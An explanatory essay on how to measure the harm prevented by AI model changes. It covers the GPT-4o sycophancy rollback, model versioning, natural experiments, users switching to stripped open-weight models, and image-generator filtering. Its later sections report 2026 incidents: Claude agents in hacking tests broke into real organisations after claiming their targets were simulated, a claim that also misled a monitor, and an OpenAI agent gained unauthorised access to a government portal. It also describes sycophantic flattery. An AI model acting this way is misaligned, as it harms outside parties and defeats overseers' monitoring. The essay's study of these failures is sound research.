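OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of an updated model to the reward signals that scored its replies during training. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable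 replies.

OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Because people tend to like flattery, this test was badly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions.

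The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. So the quickest remedy was at the system level, although the fault was in the model. OpenAI has published no estimate of how many people the update harmed, so the episode is much better evidence of how widely a bad change can spread than of how much harm it causes.

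OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and developed a broader check. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. To estimate how often a fault will appear after launch, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Across 20 kinds of bad behaviour, the median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

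The replay method cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This is a serious limit for conversations about suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that one message in 2,000 contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the model replied badly to 1% of those, the fault would appear in one in 200,000 messages, at the limit of what the method can measure. A replay also cannot show what a user would have done after reading the new reply.

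### Which version people were using

To study whether an update affected people's health, outside researchers need to know which model those people were using and when it changed. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examined public documentation from seven model developers and six companies that host models to check whether each provider named the exact version it had tested, let users see which version was replying, and explained which changes would lead it to test again. None of the 13 did all three. The audit also found that models' behaviour varied with the language, the host and the date, but outsiders could not tell why without version records.

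In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one tested. For example, OpenAI's original safety report on GPT-5 uses general model names and does not match them to the dated versions that developers can rent.

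A model can also change many times under the same name. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over 19 months. A pharmacy that used such a name would automatically receive each improvement, along with any mistake like the GPT-4o update. If it chose a fixed version, it would avoid new mistakes but miss new fixes.

One person did the scoring for *Silent Updates*, though a co-author checked the evidence afterwards. A lack of public records does not mean that the tested and deployed models differ. Better records are possible, because the hosting company Replicate already gives each model version a unique code calculated from its contents.

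Six of the nine developers also have terms of service that prohibit or could discourage outside testing. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that researchers who rely on hosted models publish a small set of repeated checks with their results, so readers can see whether a model changed. These checks would help detect an update but would not show who received it.

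Uncertainty about when a model was updated can make a real benefit look smaller. If a quarter of the conversations researchers count as coming after an update still used the old model, a fix that prevents 20 injuries would appear to prevent 15. OpenAI did better than usual in October 2025, when it published the dates of both models, but outsiders still could not tell whose messages it had routed to another model.

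### Comparing people before and after an update

If researchers had a reliable date for a model update, they could treat it as a natural experiment. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) recommend using differences between model versions and changes to safety filters in this way. They also warn against relying on platform data alone, which cover only people who use AI, and compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes.

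A before-and-after comparison cannot on its own show what effect a model change had. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 reviews of the companion app Character.AI to the version available when each was posted. Average ratings rose and fell by about 0.3 stars from one version to the next. But the study had no comparison group and did not follow individuals, so a lower average could reflect a server failure, a news story or a different set of reviewers. The developer could also change the model on its servers without releasing a new app version.

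A difference-in-differences design uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the model update. In an invented example, pharmacy chain A's chatbot switches to a safer model on 1 March, while chain B's keeps its old one. Researchers count hospital admissions for medication problems per 100,000 customers at each chain in the six months before and after the switch.

| | Before | After | Change |
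|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A, updated model | 80 | 66 | −14 |
| Chain B, old model | 75 | 71 | −4 |
| Difference in the changes | | | −10 |

Admissions per 100,000 customers fell by 14 at chain A after the update and by four at chain B, which kept the same model. If chain A would otherwise have followed chain B's trend, the update prevented ten admissions per 100,000 customers, or about 13% of the 76 expected without it. The count covers all customers, not only chatbot users, because an update can change who uses the chatbot. If a fifth of customers used it and the others were unaffected, the update prevented 50 admissions per 100,000 users.

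Even this large effect would be hard to detect. With a million customers in each chain, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21 fewer admissions per 100,000 to one more, which includes zero. With four million in each, it would run from about 15 fewer to five fewer.

The main assumption is that the two chains would have followed the same trend without the update. Researchers can examine this by checking whether admissions moved together for several years beforehand, as Alpert and colleagues did with heroin deaths. They should also try more than one comparison group. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used a difference-in-differences design to study people who started using AI companions. The increase in their use of emotional words was significant relative to one comparison group but not the other two.

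A second change at the same time can also distort the result. If chain A also reopened its weekend phone line in March, the ten prevented admissions would be the combined effect of the model change and the phone line. OpenAI's October figures have the same problem, and a larger sample would not solve it.

Some of chain B's customers may also use the updated model somewhere else. If they got a quarter of the benefit that way, the update would truly prevent about 13 admissions, but the comparison would show only ten. Others may switch chains or chatbots because of the update, so researchers should count people in the group where they started.

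Hospital admissions could also be a misleading measure of harm. A chatbot that recognises emergencies better might send more people to hospital in time, so admissions would rise while deaths fell. Researchers would need to count deaths and lasting injuries too. Because these are rarer, detecting a change in them would require data from even more customers.

The GPT-4o episode had some advantages as a natural experiment because OpenAI released the update with little notice and reversed it on known dates. But the update lasted less than a week, which is too short to reveal effects that build up slowly.

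A developer could avoid several of these problems by giving an update to a random half of its users first. Developers already run similar A/B tests, but they usually measure ratings and replies instead of health. Parikh and colleagues recommend legal requirements to share data, with privacy protections, so that independent researchers could link the developer's records of who received the update to hospitals' records of who was admitted.

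## What happens when users can switch to a less restricted model

When a developer makes its model safer, some people may switch to another model and do the same harmful things there. The developer can see in its own records what people stopped doing on its model, but not whether they now do it elsewhere. The net effect of the change is the harm it prevents on the safer model minus the harm that moves to other models.

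Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse a certain kind of request. The refusals block 1,000 harmful uses a month, but people take 40% of those uses to a less restricted model. One unit of harm is the harm from one such use of the original model.

| Harm per use on the substitute | Uses that move | Harm that moves | Net harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 400 | 200 | 800 |
| The same | 400 | 400 | 600 |
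| Twice as much | 400 | 800 | 200 |

The developer would see 1,000 fewer harmful uses in all three cases. If 40% of those uses move to a less restricted model, the fix increases total harm only if each use there is more than 2.5 times as harmful. British household gas and OxyContin show that real substitution can fall on either side of the break-even point.

The substitute may do less harm because it is less capable, but the gap is often small. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. The substitute may also do more harm if people run it on their own computers, where no company can monitor its use or cut off their access.

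The people who switch may also be the most dangerous. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 harmful uses came from determined abusers, who all switch, and 700 from casual users, who take only 100 of their uses elsewhere. The share that moves is still 40%. But if each determined use does five times as much harm as a casual one, total harm falls by only 27%, even if the substitute is no worse than the original, while the number of harmful uses falls by 60%.

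### How many stripped models there are

When a model refuses a request, users can switch to an open-weight model from which someone has removed the safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) counts such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Keyword searches and checks of prolific accounts produced 17,727 candidate repositories (project pages), about 30% of which OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected as false hits.

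The remaining 12,360 included 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies. One has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models remain elsewhere.

A similar search of GitHub, where programmers share code, found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a stripped model. 10a Labs classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and writing malware. It classified the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

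Nobody checked the AI's sorting against a hand-labelled sample, so its error rate is unknown. The survey counts repositories instead of users, so a model that thousands of people run counts the same as one that nobody has opened. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. The applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each, so most are probably small.

These figures can't show what share of all AI use involves stripped models. The 25% is a share of the applications in the survey, and a malicious application may have one user or 10,000. OpenAI can count ChatGPT's weekly users, but there is no comparable count of people running stripped models on their own machines.

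It is also unclear how many of these people a safer model would have stopped. A fraudster who turned to a stripped model after a refusal is a case of substitution. But one who wanted an ordinary-looking phishing email could probably have got it from a mainstream model, and a novelist who wanted a violent scene may have done no harm with either. General chatbots, the largest group of applications at 37%, could serve all three. Researchers would have to follow people after a refusal to estimate the share who switch.

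The survey offers weak evidence that convenience matters. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the output of original stripped models jumped from about 89 a month to about 338, so 10a Labs links the growth in applications more to easier distribution than to a larger supply of models. If that is right, even people willing to build software on a stripped model are influenced by how easy it is to get.

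### Stable Diffusion and its filtered successor

The image generator Stable Diffusion shows how users respond to a safer model over a longer period. Its first versions, released as open weights in 2022, learned from web images, some of them explicit. In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2, trained without explicit images. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, wrote, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Some users accused the company of censorship, and one group planned to raise money for an unrestricted alternative.

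Stable Diffusion users could switch to a less restricted model because they still had an older version on their computers. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory study of the images used to train Stable Diffusion, called an older version "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery", as O'Brien and Hadero (2023) report in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o from every user, but nobody could do the same with this older version of Stable Diffusion.

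In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether developers' choices were associated with later misuse. They counted explicit search results and user-modified models on Civitai, a website for sharing image generators and their output.

| Version | Explicit images filtered from training | Explicit search results | Explicit models | Explicit models per ordinary model |
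|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | No effective filter | 179,345 or more | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | Yes | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (2023) | No details published | 300,000 or more | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Explicit use nearly vanished with the filtered version 2 and returned with SDXL, so later use did track the developer's choices. But the raw counts exaggerate the filter's effect, because version 2 was unpopular for all uses. The ratios imply about 76,000 ordinary models for version 1 and fewer than 1,000 for version 2. The number of explicit models fell by 99.5%, while their ratio to ordinary models fell by about 59%.

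Neither figure isolates the filter's effect. The 59% leaves out part of that effect, because some people abandoned version 2 when they found it couldn't make explicit images. Others may have left because it no longer imitated their favourite artists, a loss Mostaque blamed on a change to a different component. Kamachee and colleagues also use explicit content as a proxy for sexual images of people who never consented, though much explicit content depicts no real person.

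The evidence on video generators is less consistent. Only two of ten developers, Alibaba and the maker of CogVideoX, reported filtering explicit content out of their training data. The share of search results for Alibaba's Wan model was 2.5 times as high on explicit forums as on ordinary ones, the highest ratio of the ten. CogVideoX's ratio was 0.08, but LTX-Video and Mochi 1, whose developers mentioned no filtering, had even lower ratios. Alibaba's report describes its filter in only one sentence, and the filter may have been weak, so a buyer could learn little from knowing that a developer had used one.

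None of these counts shows that version 2 reduced the total amount of abuse. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected sexual images of real people from a 4chan board in early 2026. A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, including SDXL. Of the explicit models that users shared through one archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but remained available.

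Filtering may therefore help most when developers do it before the first release. Version 2 could not displace a model that people already had and preferred. Kamachee and colleagues argue that early releases shape habits and tools for years, and that the existence of one unsafe model is a poor reason to release another.

### A controlled test of filtering

An experiment can separate the effect of filtering from the effects of the other changes in version 2, which usage counts cannot do. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data to test whether removing pictures of children would prevent a model from producing abuse images. For legal and ethical reasons, they used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in.

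The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, so filtering a dataset with 100 million such pictures would leave six million. The filter made the test image harder to produce, but a user needed at most 12 prompts to have a high probability of producing it. For open-weight models, Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering gives no protection, because further training can restore a missing concept even if the filter was perfect.

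Filtering also affected innocent requests. Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that playgrounds became harder to generate and that the women in pictures of a "mother" looked noticeably older. An ordinary user would see these effects on every such request, while an abuser could get around the filter with modest effort.

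The result may not apply equally to other dangers. Bengio and colleagues describe early evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. A model can combine two familiar visual ideas more easily than it can reconstruct a long technical procedure.

### Determined and casual abusers

Creţu describes the filter as "not hard enough to stop a determined user", which leaves open what it does to everyone else. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

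1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance that a single attempt at misuse succeeds from 80% to 20%. Among people who try only once, successful misuse falls by three quarters. But someone who tries 12 times still has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The safeguard could therefore prevent most casual misuse but almost no misuse by determined users.

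*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how quickly abusers find a substitute for a restricted AI model. In it, the share of sophisticated abusers who have found one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which they find substitutes. At the illustrative rate of 0.95 a year, 61% have a substitute after one year, so the restriction mostly delays them. Opportunistic abusers rarely look for a substitute, and safeguards that an expert could remove may still deter them. Whether this justifies the safeguards depends on how much they hinder legitimate users, including people defending against attacks. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumed values, and the best release policy depended strongly on the ranges chosen for those values.

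The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides evidence about casual use. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users of the social network X rushed to request similar images of other people. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to The New York Times (2026). Over one day, a researcher counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" Grok images an hour, while five leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 (as reported in Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

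Determined abusers could already use those other sites, so most of the surge probably came from people who would not have looked for one. The comparison is rough because "sexually suggestive" is a broad category and the count covers only one day near the start of a craze. But it suggests that restricting a popular product can prevent a lot of misuse even when substitutes exist.

X later limited image requests to paying subscribers and seems to have added other safeguards. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of sampled Grok images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by mid-January. But people could get far more explicit images from Grok's own website and app, so the nearest substitute came from the same company. AI Forensics did not track how many users switched to the website or app. The restrictions on X were also at least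 partly system-level, so the episode does not show what a change to the model alone would do.

Casual users may also switch more readily as substitutes get easier to use. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that turn photographs of real people into nude images, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported that traffic to ten leading sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, although a major site for sharing such images had closed. Cui and colleagues found that people without technical skill on 4chan made requests to a small group of skilled producers. These totals show that switching is easy, but they don't measure how many visitors came because another model had refused them.

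Small obstacles affect people's choices in online piracy, which is a similar market. Kamachee and colleagues cite research that found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though anyone determined to find a pirated film still could.

### Harm that nobody intends

A customer who asks a pharmacy's chatbot about tablets has no reason to avoid a safer model, so the share of accidental harm that moves to other models should be close to zero. Fine-tuning can still undo part of the safety improvement, even if no users switch.

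Users who mean no harm may still switch models, because switching depends on whether they want the behaviour that the fix removes. Some users liked GPT-4o's flattery, and a lonely person may prefer a companion that always agrees. Training a model to stop flattering people could therefore lose more users than training it to give correct dosages.

A fix can also drive people away by refusing harmless requests. Suppose it prevents 50 injuries but wrongly refuses 10,000 questions, and customers take 2,000 of those questions to a less careful chatbot. If 1% of its answers cause an injury, the switch causes 20 injuries and reduces the net benefit to 30 injuries prevented. The earlier calculation leaves out these injuries because it starts from the harmful uses the fix blocked, and these questions were harmless.

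The companies that build applications can switch too. About 16% of the applications in the 10a Labs survey were document-processing tools, whose makers may have wanted a model that would not refuse to summarise an unpleasant file. If the pharmacy's model kept refusing ordinary questions about overdoses, the pharmacy might replace it with a less restricted one, and all its customers would then be using that model without having chosen it.

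## What incident records and case investigations show

People who study AI incidents start with harm that has happened and work back to its causes, whereas trials and product measurements start with a model and look for its effects. The most comprehensive collection, the AI Incident Database, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, including some near misses. Most of what its editors know about these incidents comes from journalists.

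*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) used the database to classify how AI causes harm. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had already examined more than 200 incidents, but had not picked them at random. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from those incidents, then tested the list on a new random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
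| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images |
| Misuse | A user does harm the developer did not intend | Cloned celebrity voices used for hate speech |
| Attack | Someone tampers with or tricks a system | Prompts that get round ChatGPT's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | Wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition |
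| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising a system miss its errors or don't overrule it | Drivers who stop watching the road in partly automated cars |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended in a setting it does not suit | A gunfire detector that slowed the police |

AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. Another 48 were either harm by design or misuse, but Hoffmann couldn't tell which because outsiders can rarely find out what model a harmful product contains.

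### Why a better model would not prevent 89 in 200

Many of the systems in the database were not built on a general-purpose model, so 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%) is not a reliable count of those that better underlying models would have prevented. In Arkansas, for example, an algorithm decided how many hours of home care disabled people received. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme. Correcting the algorithm would have helped them a great deal, but changes to models such as GPT or Claude would not have affected it.

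The mechanisms also overlap, so Hoffmann's counts add up to more than 200. One incident can involve both a faulty system and a supervisor who missed the fault. Better supervision might have prevented some of the 89 incidents, and others might have happened even with a better model.

The count of 89 is not an upper limit either, because a better model might have prevented some of the other incidents. For example, a developer can train a voice generator to refuse to imitate celebrities, or leave explicit pictures out of an image generator's training data.

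The published counts support few conclusions, as the two invented scenarios below show. Both assume that the 48 uncertain incidents and the 89 failures do not overlap.

| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI failures that involved a general-purpose model | 20 of 89 | 70 of 89 |
| Share of those that a model-level fix prevents | 30% | 80% |
| Failures prevented | 6 | 56 |
| Uncertain misuse or design cases prevented | 2 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
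| Total prevented | 8 of 200 (4%) | 72 of 200 (36%) |

To narrow this range, somebody would have to identify the model in each incident and judge what a fix would have changed.

Even a precise answer would describe only the incidents in the database. Journalists prefer striking stories, so Hoffmann expects integration harm to be underrepresented compared with misuse. Slow harms, such as a companion chatbot's effect on someone's friendships, rarely appear as incidents. An entry may also cover one injury or thousands, so the percentage of incidents involving a type of harm doesn't measure how much of the total harm it accounts for.

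Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. The evidence is a series of cases in which simple, single-purpose systems did serious damage. These cases prove that a system doesn't have to be advanced to be dangerous, but they don't establish a weak correlation, because that would require knowing how much people used each kind of system and how often it went wrong.

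### What a fix could have changed in four cases

In 2016, the Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts officers. According to a 2024 evaluation that Hoffmann cites, the system led to about 70 dispatches a day over the next six years, a twofold increase. Officers were slower to set out for emergency calls, arrived later and were less likely to make an arrest.

If many of the alerts were false, a more accurate detector would have saved some of the officers' time. But even a perfect detector would have sent them to real gunfire that nobody had reported, and they couldn't have answered other calls while there. The department could have hired more officers or ranked the alerts below urgent calls without changing the detector.

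Starbucks used software to predict how busy each shop would be and assign shifts to match. Workers' schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Better predictions might have made this worse, because a schedule that follows customer numbers more closely probably changes more often. The software needed a different goal, one that included the harm late changes cause staff.

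A scheduling tool has that goal built in, whereas a manager using a general-purpose model would supply it in a prompt. A developer could train the model to point out that a schedule gives people only two days' notice, but the manager could ignore the warning.

A better model would have made much more difference in the British visa case, which Hoffmann uses to illustrate failed oversight. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had paid someone else to take their English test. The software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Two employees had to agree before ETS invalidated a result, yet reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and called the rest questionable. The British government cancelled thousands of visas because of these results and began deporting people.

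A flag that applies to 97% of people is almost worthless as evidence. If 20% of the test-takers had cheated and the software had caught them all, 20 of every 97 flagged recordings, or 20.6%, would involve cheating, compared with 20% of all recordings. Most of the victims would have been spared if the software had flagged few honest people, or if a manager had looked at the total number of flags and stopped the process.

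Requiring two reviewers gave little protection if both started by assuming the software was right. Hoffmann thinks such deference probably influenced them. It would also have limited the benefit of better software, because the reviewers would still have approved its remaining errors.

People can also defer to software because disagreeing is risky. NarxCare, a tool for American doctors and pharmacists, scores each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions, but many states require prescribers to consult the system, and in some the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors afraid of losing their licences have cut prescriptions even for patients who need them. A more accurate score would help patients whom the tool wrongly rates as risky, but it would not reduce doctors' fear of the police.

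### Agents that entered real systems

None of those four tools was a general-purpose model. Several incidents in 2026 involved general-purpose models, and investigators had detailed logs of what the models did. Journalists rarely get such logs.

Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It had asked Claude models to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but an error in a test environment built by an outside company had left them connected. The models entered the systems of three real organisations. As is standard in such tests, they were running without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's released models.

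Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as an operational mistake. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from that position. A month after the first disclosure, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models' alignment.

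*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why Anthropic changed its view and adds a fourth incident that the company's first search had missed. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was simulated, and the company had accepted these statements as sincere. On closer study, it found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to do harm to finish the task.

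The models did this to different degrees. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet and stopped when it realised its mistake.

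Anthropic edited what Mythos 5 had seen and restarted it from points in the log to test whether better information would have stopped it. Stronger hints that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue. The same setup error therefore exposed different weaknesses in the two models, and a warning that worked for one might have failed for the other.

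### Two causes that each account for all the harm

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models could also have prevented them by stopping at the first good evidence that their targets were real. Either change alone would have prevented all the harm, so it makes no sense to assign, say, 60% of the blame to the setup and 40% to the model. Brain damage from phenylketonuria can't be divided between genes and diet for the same reason, since it occurs only if a child has both the genetic fault and an ordinary diet.

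Two partial fixes can prevent less harm together than the sum of what each would prevent alone. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the same rates applied to 100 test runs accidentally connected to the internet, and that better checks would have halved the number of such runs. With neither fix, about 80 runs would include a severely harmful action. Using a newer model would prevent about 50 of these and better checks about 40, but both together would prevent about 65 rather than 90.

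| | Connected runs | Harmful runs | Harmful runs prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fix | 100 | 80 | – |
| Newer model | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Better checks | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Both | 50 | 15 | 65 |

Of 80 harmful runs, one fix alone prevents 50 and the other alone prevents 40. Together they prevent 65 rather than 90, because either fix alone would have prevented some of the same runs.

The real rates were certainly much lower than in the copy, which was designed to reproduce a rare failure. In the copy, the newer models also did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real internet.

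Monitoring could also have been a sufficient remedy. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

Since any of several remedies would have worked, a company should choose among them by cost, reliability and how many other incidents they would prevent. Few remedies are better than isolation for a hacking test, but isolation is unsuitable for a product that needs the internet, such as an agent that compares medicine prices for the pharmacy.

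The connection was intentional in a test by the UK's AISI, which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these, out of the 43 runs it completed (21%). The other models were responsible for one in 79 runs (about 1%). This difference on the same challenge is strong evidence that the rate of unauthorised action depends on the model.

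The test setup also mattered in this incident. The testers had switched off safeguards against hacking, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. According to The Record, AISI accepted that its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

### The Medicare portal

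In all these tests, somebody had asked the models to break into something. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked for it. An incident with an OpenAI agent in June 2026 casts doubt on this, at least for other companies' models. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines in Australia. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, the agent tried several ways of getting the information and eventually gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a government statistics portal.

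The damage seems to have been limited. The portal holds non-sensitive information, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached personal records. OpenAI says the agent accessed aggregate statistics and file names, while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says it also wrote files to an internal server, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Investigators were still examining that allegation in September.

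An agent trained to stop when a site denies it access would probably have prevented the breach. Tighter portal security could also have prevented it, as could a monitor that blocked the agent's actions as they happened. OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, during a review of misaligned behaviour, and told the government on 10 September. Faster detection would have let officials secure the portal months earlier, but it would not have undone the breach.

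Retraining the model has an advantage here that it lacks in the hacking tests. A research agent may visit thousands of sites, and its developer can't fix the security of each one. The agent would keep a better disposition on every site, as long as that disposition survived any earlier adaptation of the model.

The delay also makes a short list of known incidents weak evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was assembling records for outside investigators. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That result is more reassuring than an absence of press reports, though an automated search can miss incidents.

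### Low risk without much credit to alignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe, partly because they lack certain hidden capabilities, partly because severe misalignment is unlikely, and partly because safeguards would probably limit the harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

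The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Based on unpublished examples in that version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Low risk can have very different causes. As a simplification, the chance of catastrophe is the chance that a model is seriously misaligned, times the chance that such a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, times the chance that the safeguards then fail. The hypothetical models below start with the same risk.

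| | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, today | 50% | 0.4% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Model B, today | 0.4% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Model A, once as capable as B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

Neither model A nor model B has caused a catastrophe, so counting catastrophes cannot distinguish them. But only B's developer deserves credit for alignment. A's risk is low because its capabilities are limited, and it would become 125 times as dangerous if it were as capable as B. METR also attributes the low risk of Anthropic's models mostly to limited capabilities, though it does not claim that they were nearly as badly aligned as A.

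Limited capability protects only temporarily when models are improving quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review covered a different danger, the automation of AI research, but the same improvements could weaken both reassurances.

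Luck can also hide a model's bad disposition. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but when the company reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face.

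Better scores on alignment tests would not establish whether these interventions reduce harm in deployed applications either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests.

Greater capability often reduces everyday harms. A more capable model, for example, should make fewer mistakes about dosages. But a pharmacy could still give alignment too much credit for its chatbot's clean record. If the chatbot can only answer questions, it has never had the chance to cancel the wrong prescription, so its record is no evidence of what it would do with that power.

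Even on familiar tasks, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chatbot has handled 10,000 requests without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At a million requests a year, that would be about 300 injuries.
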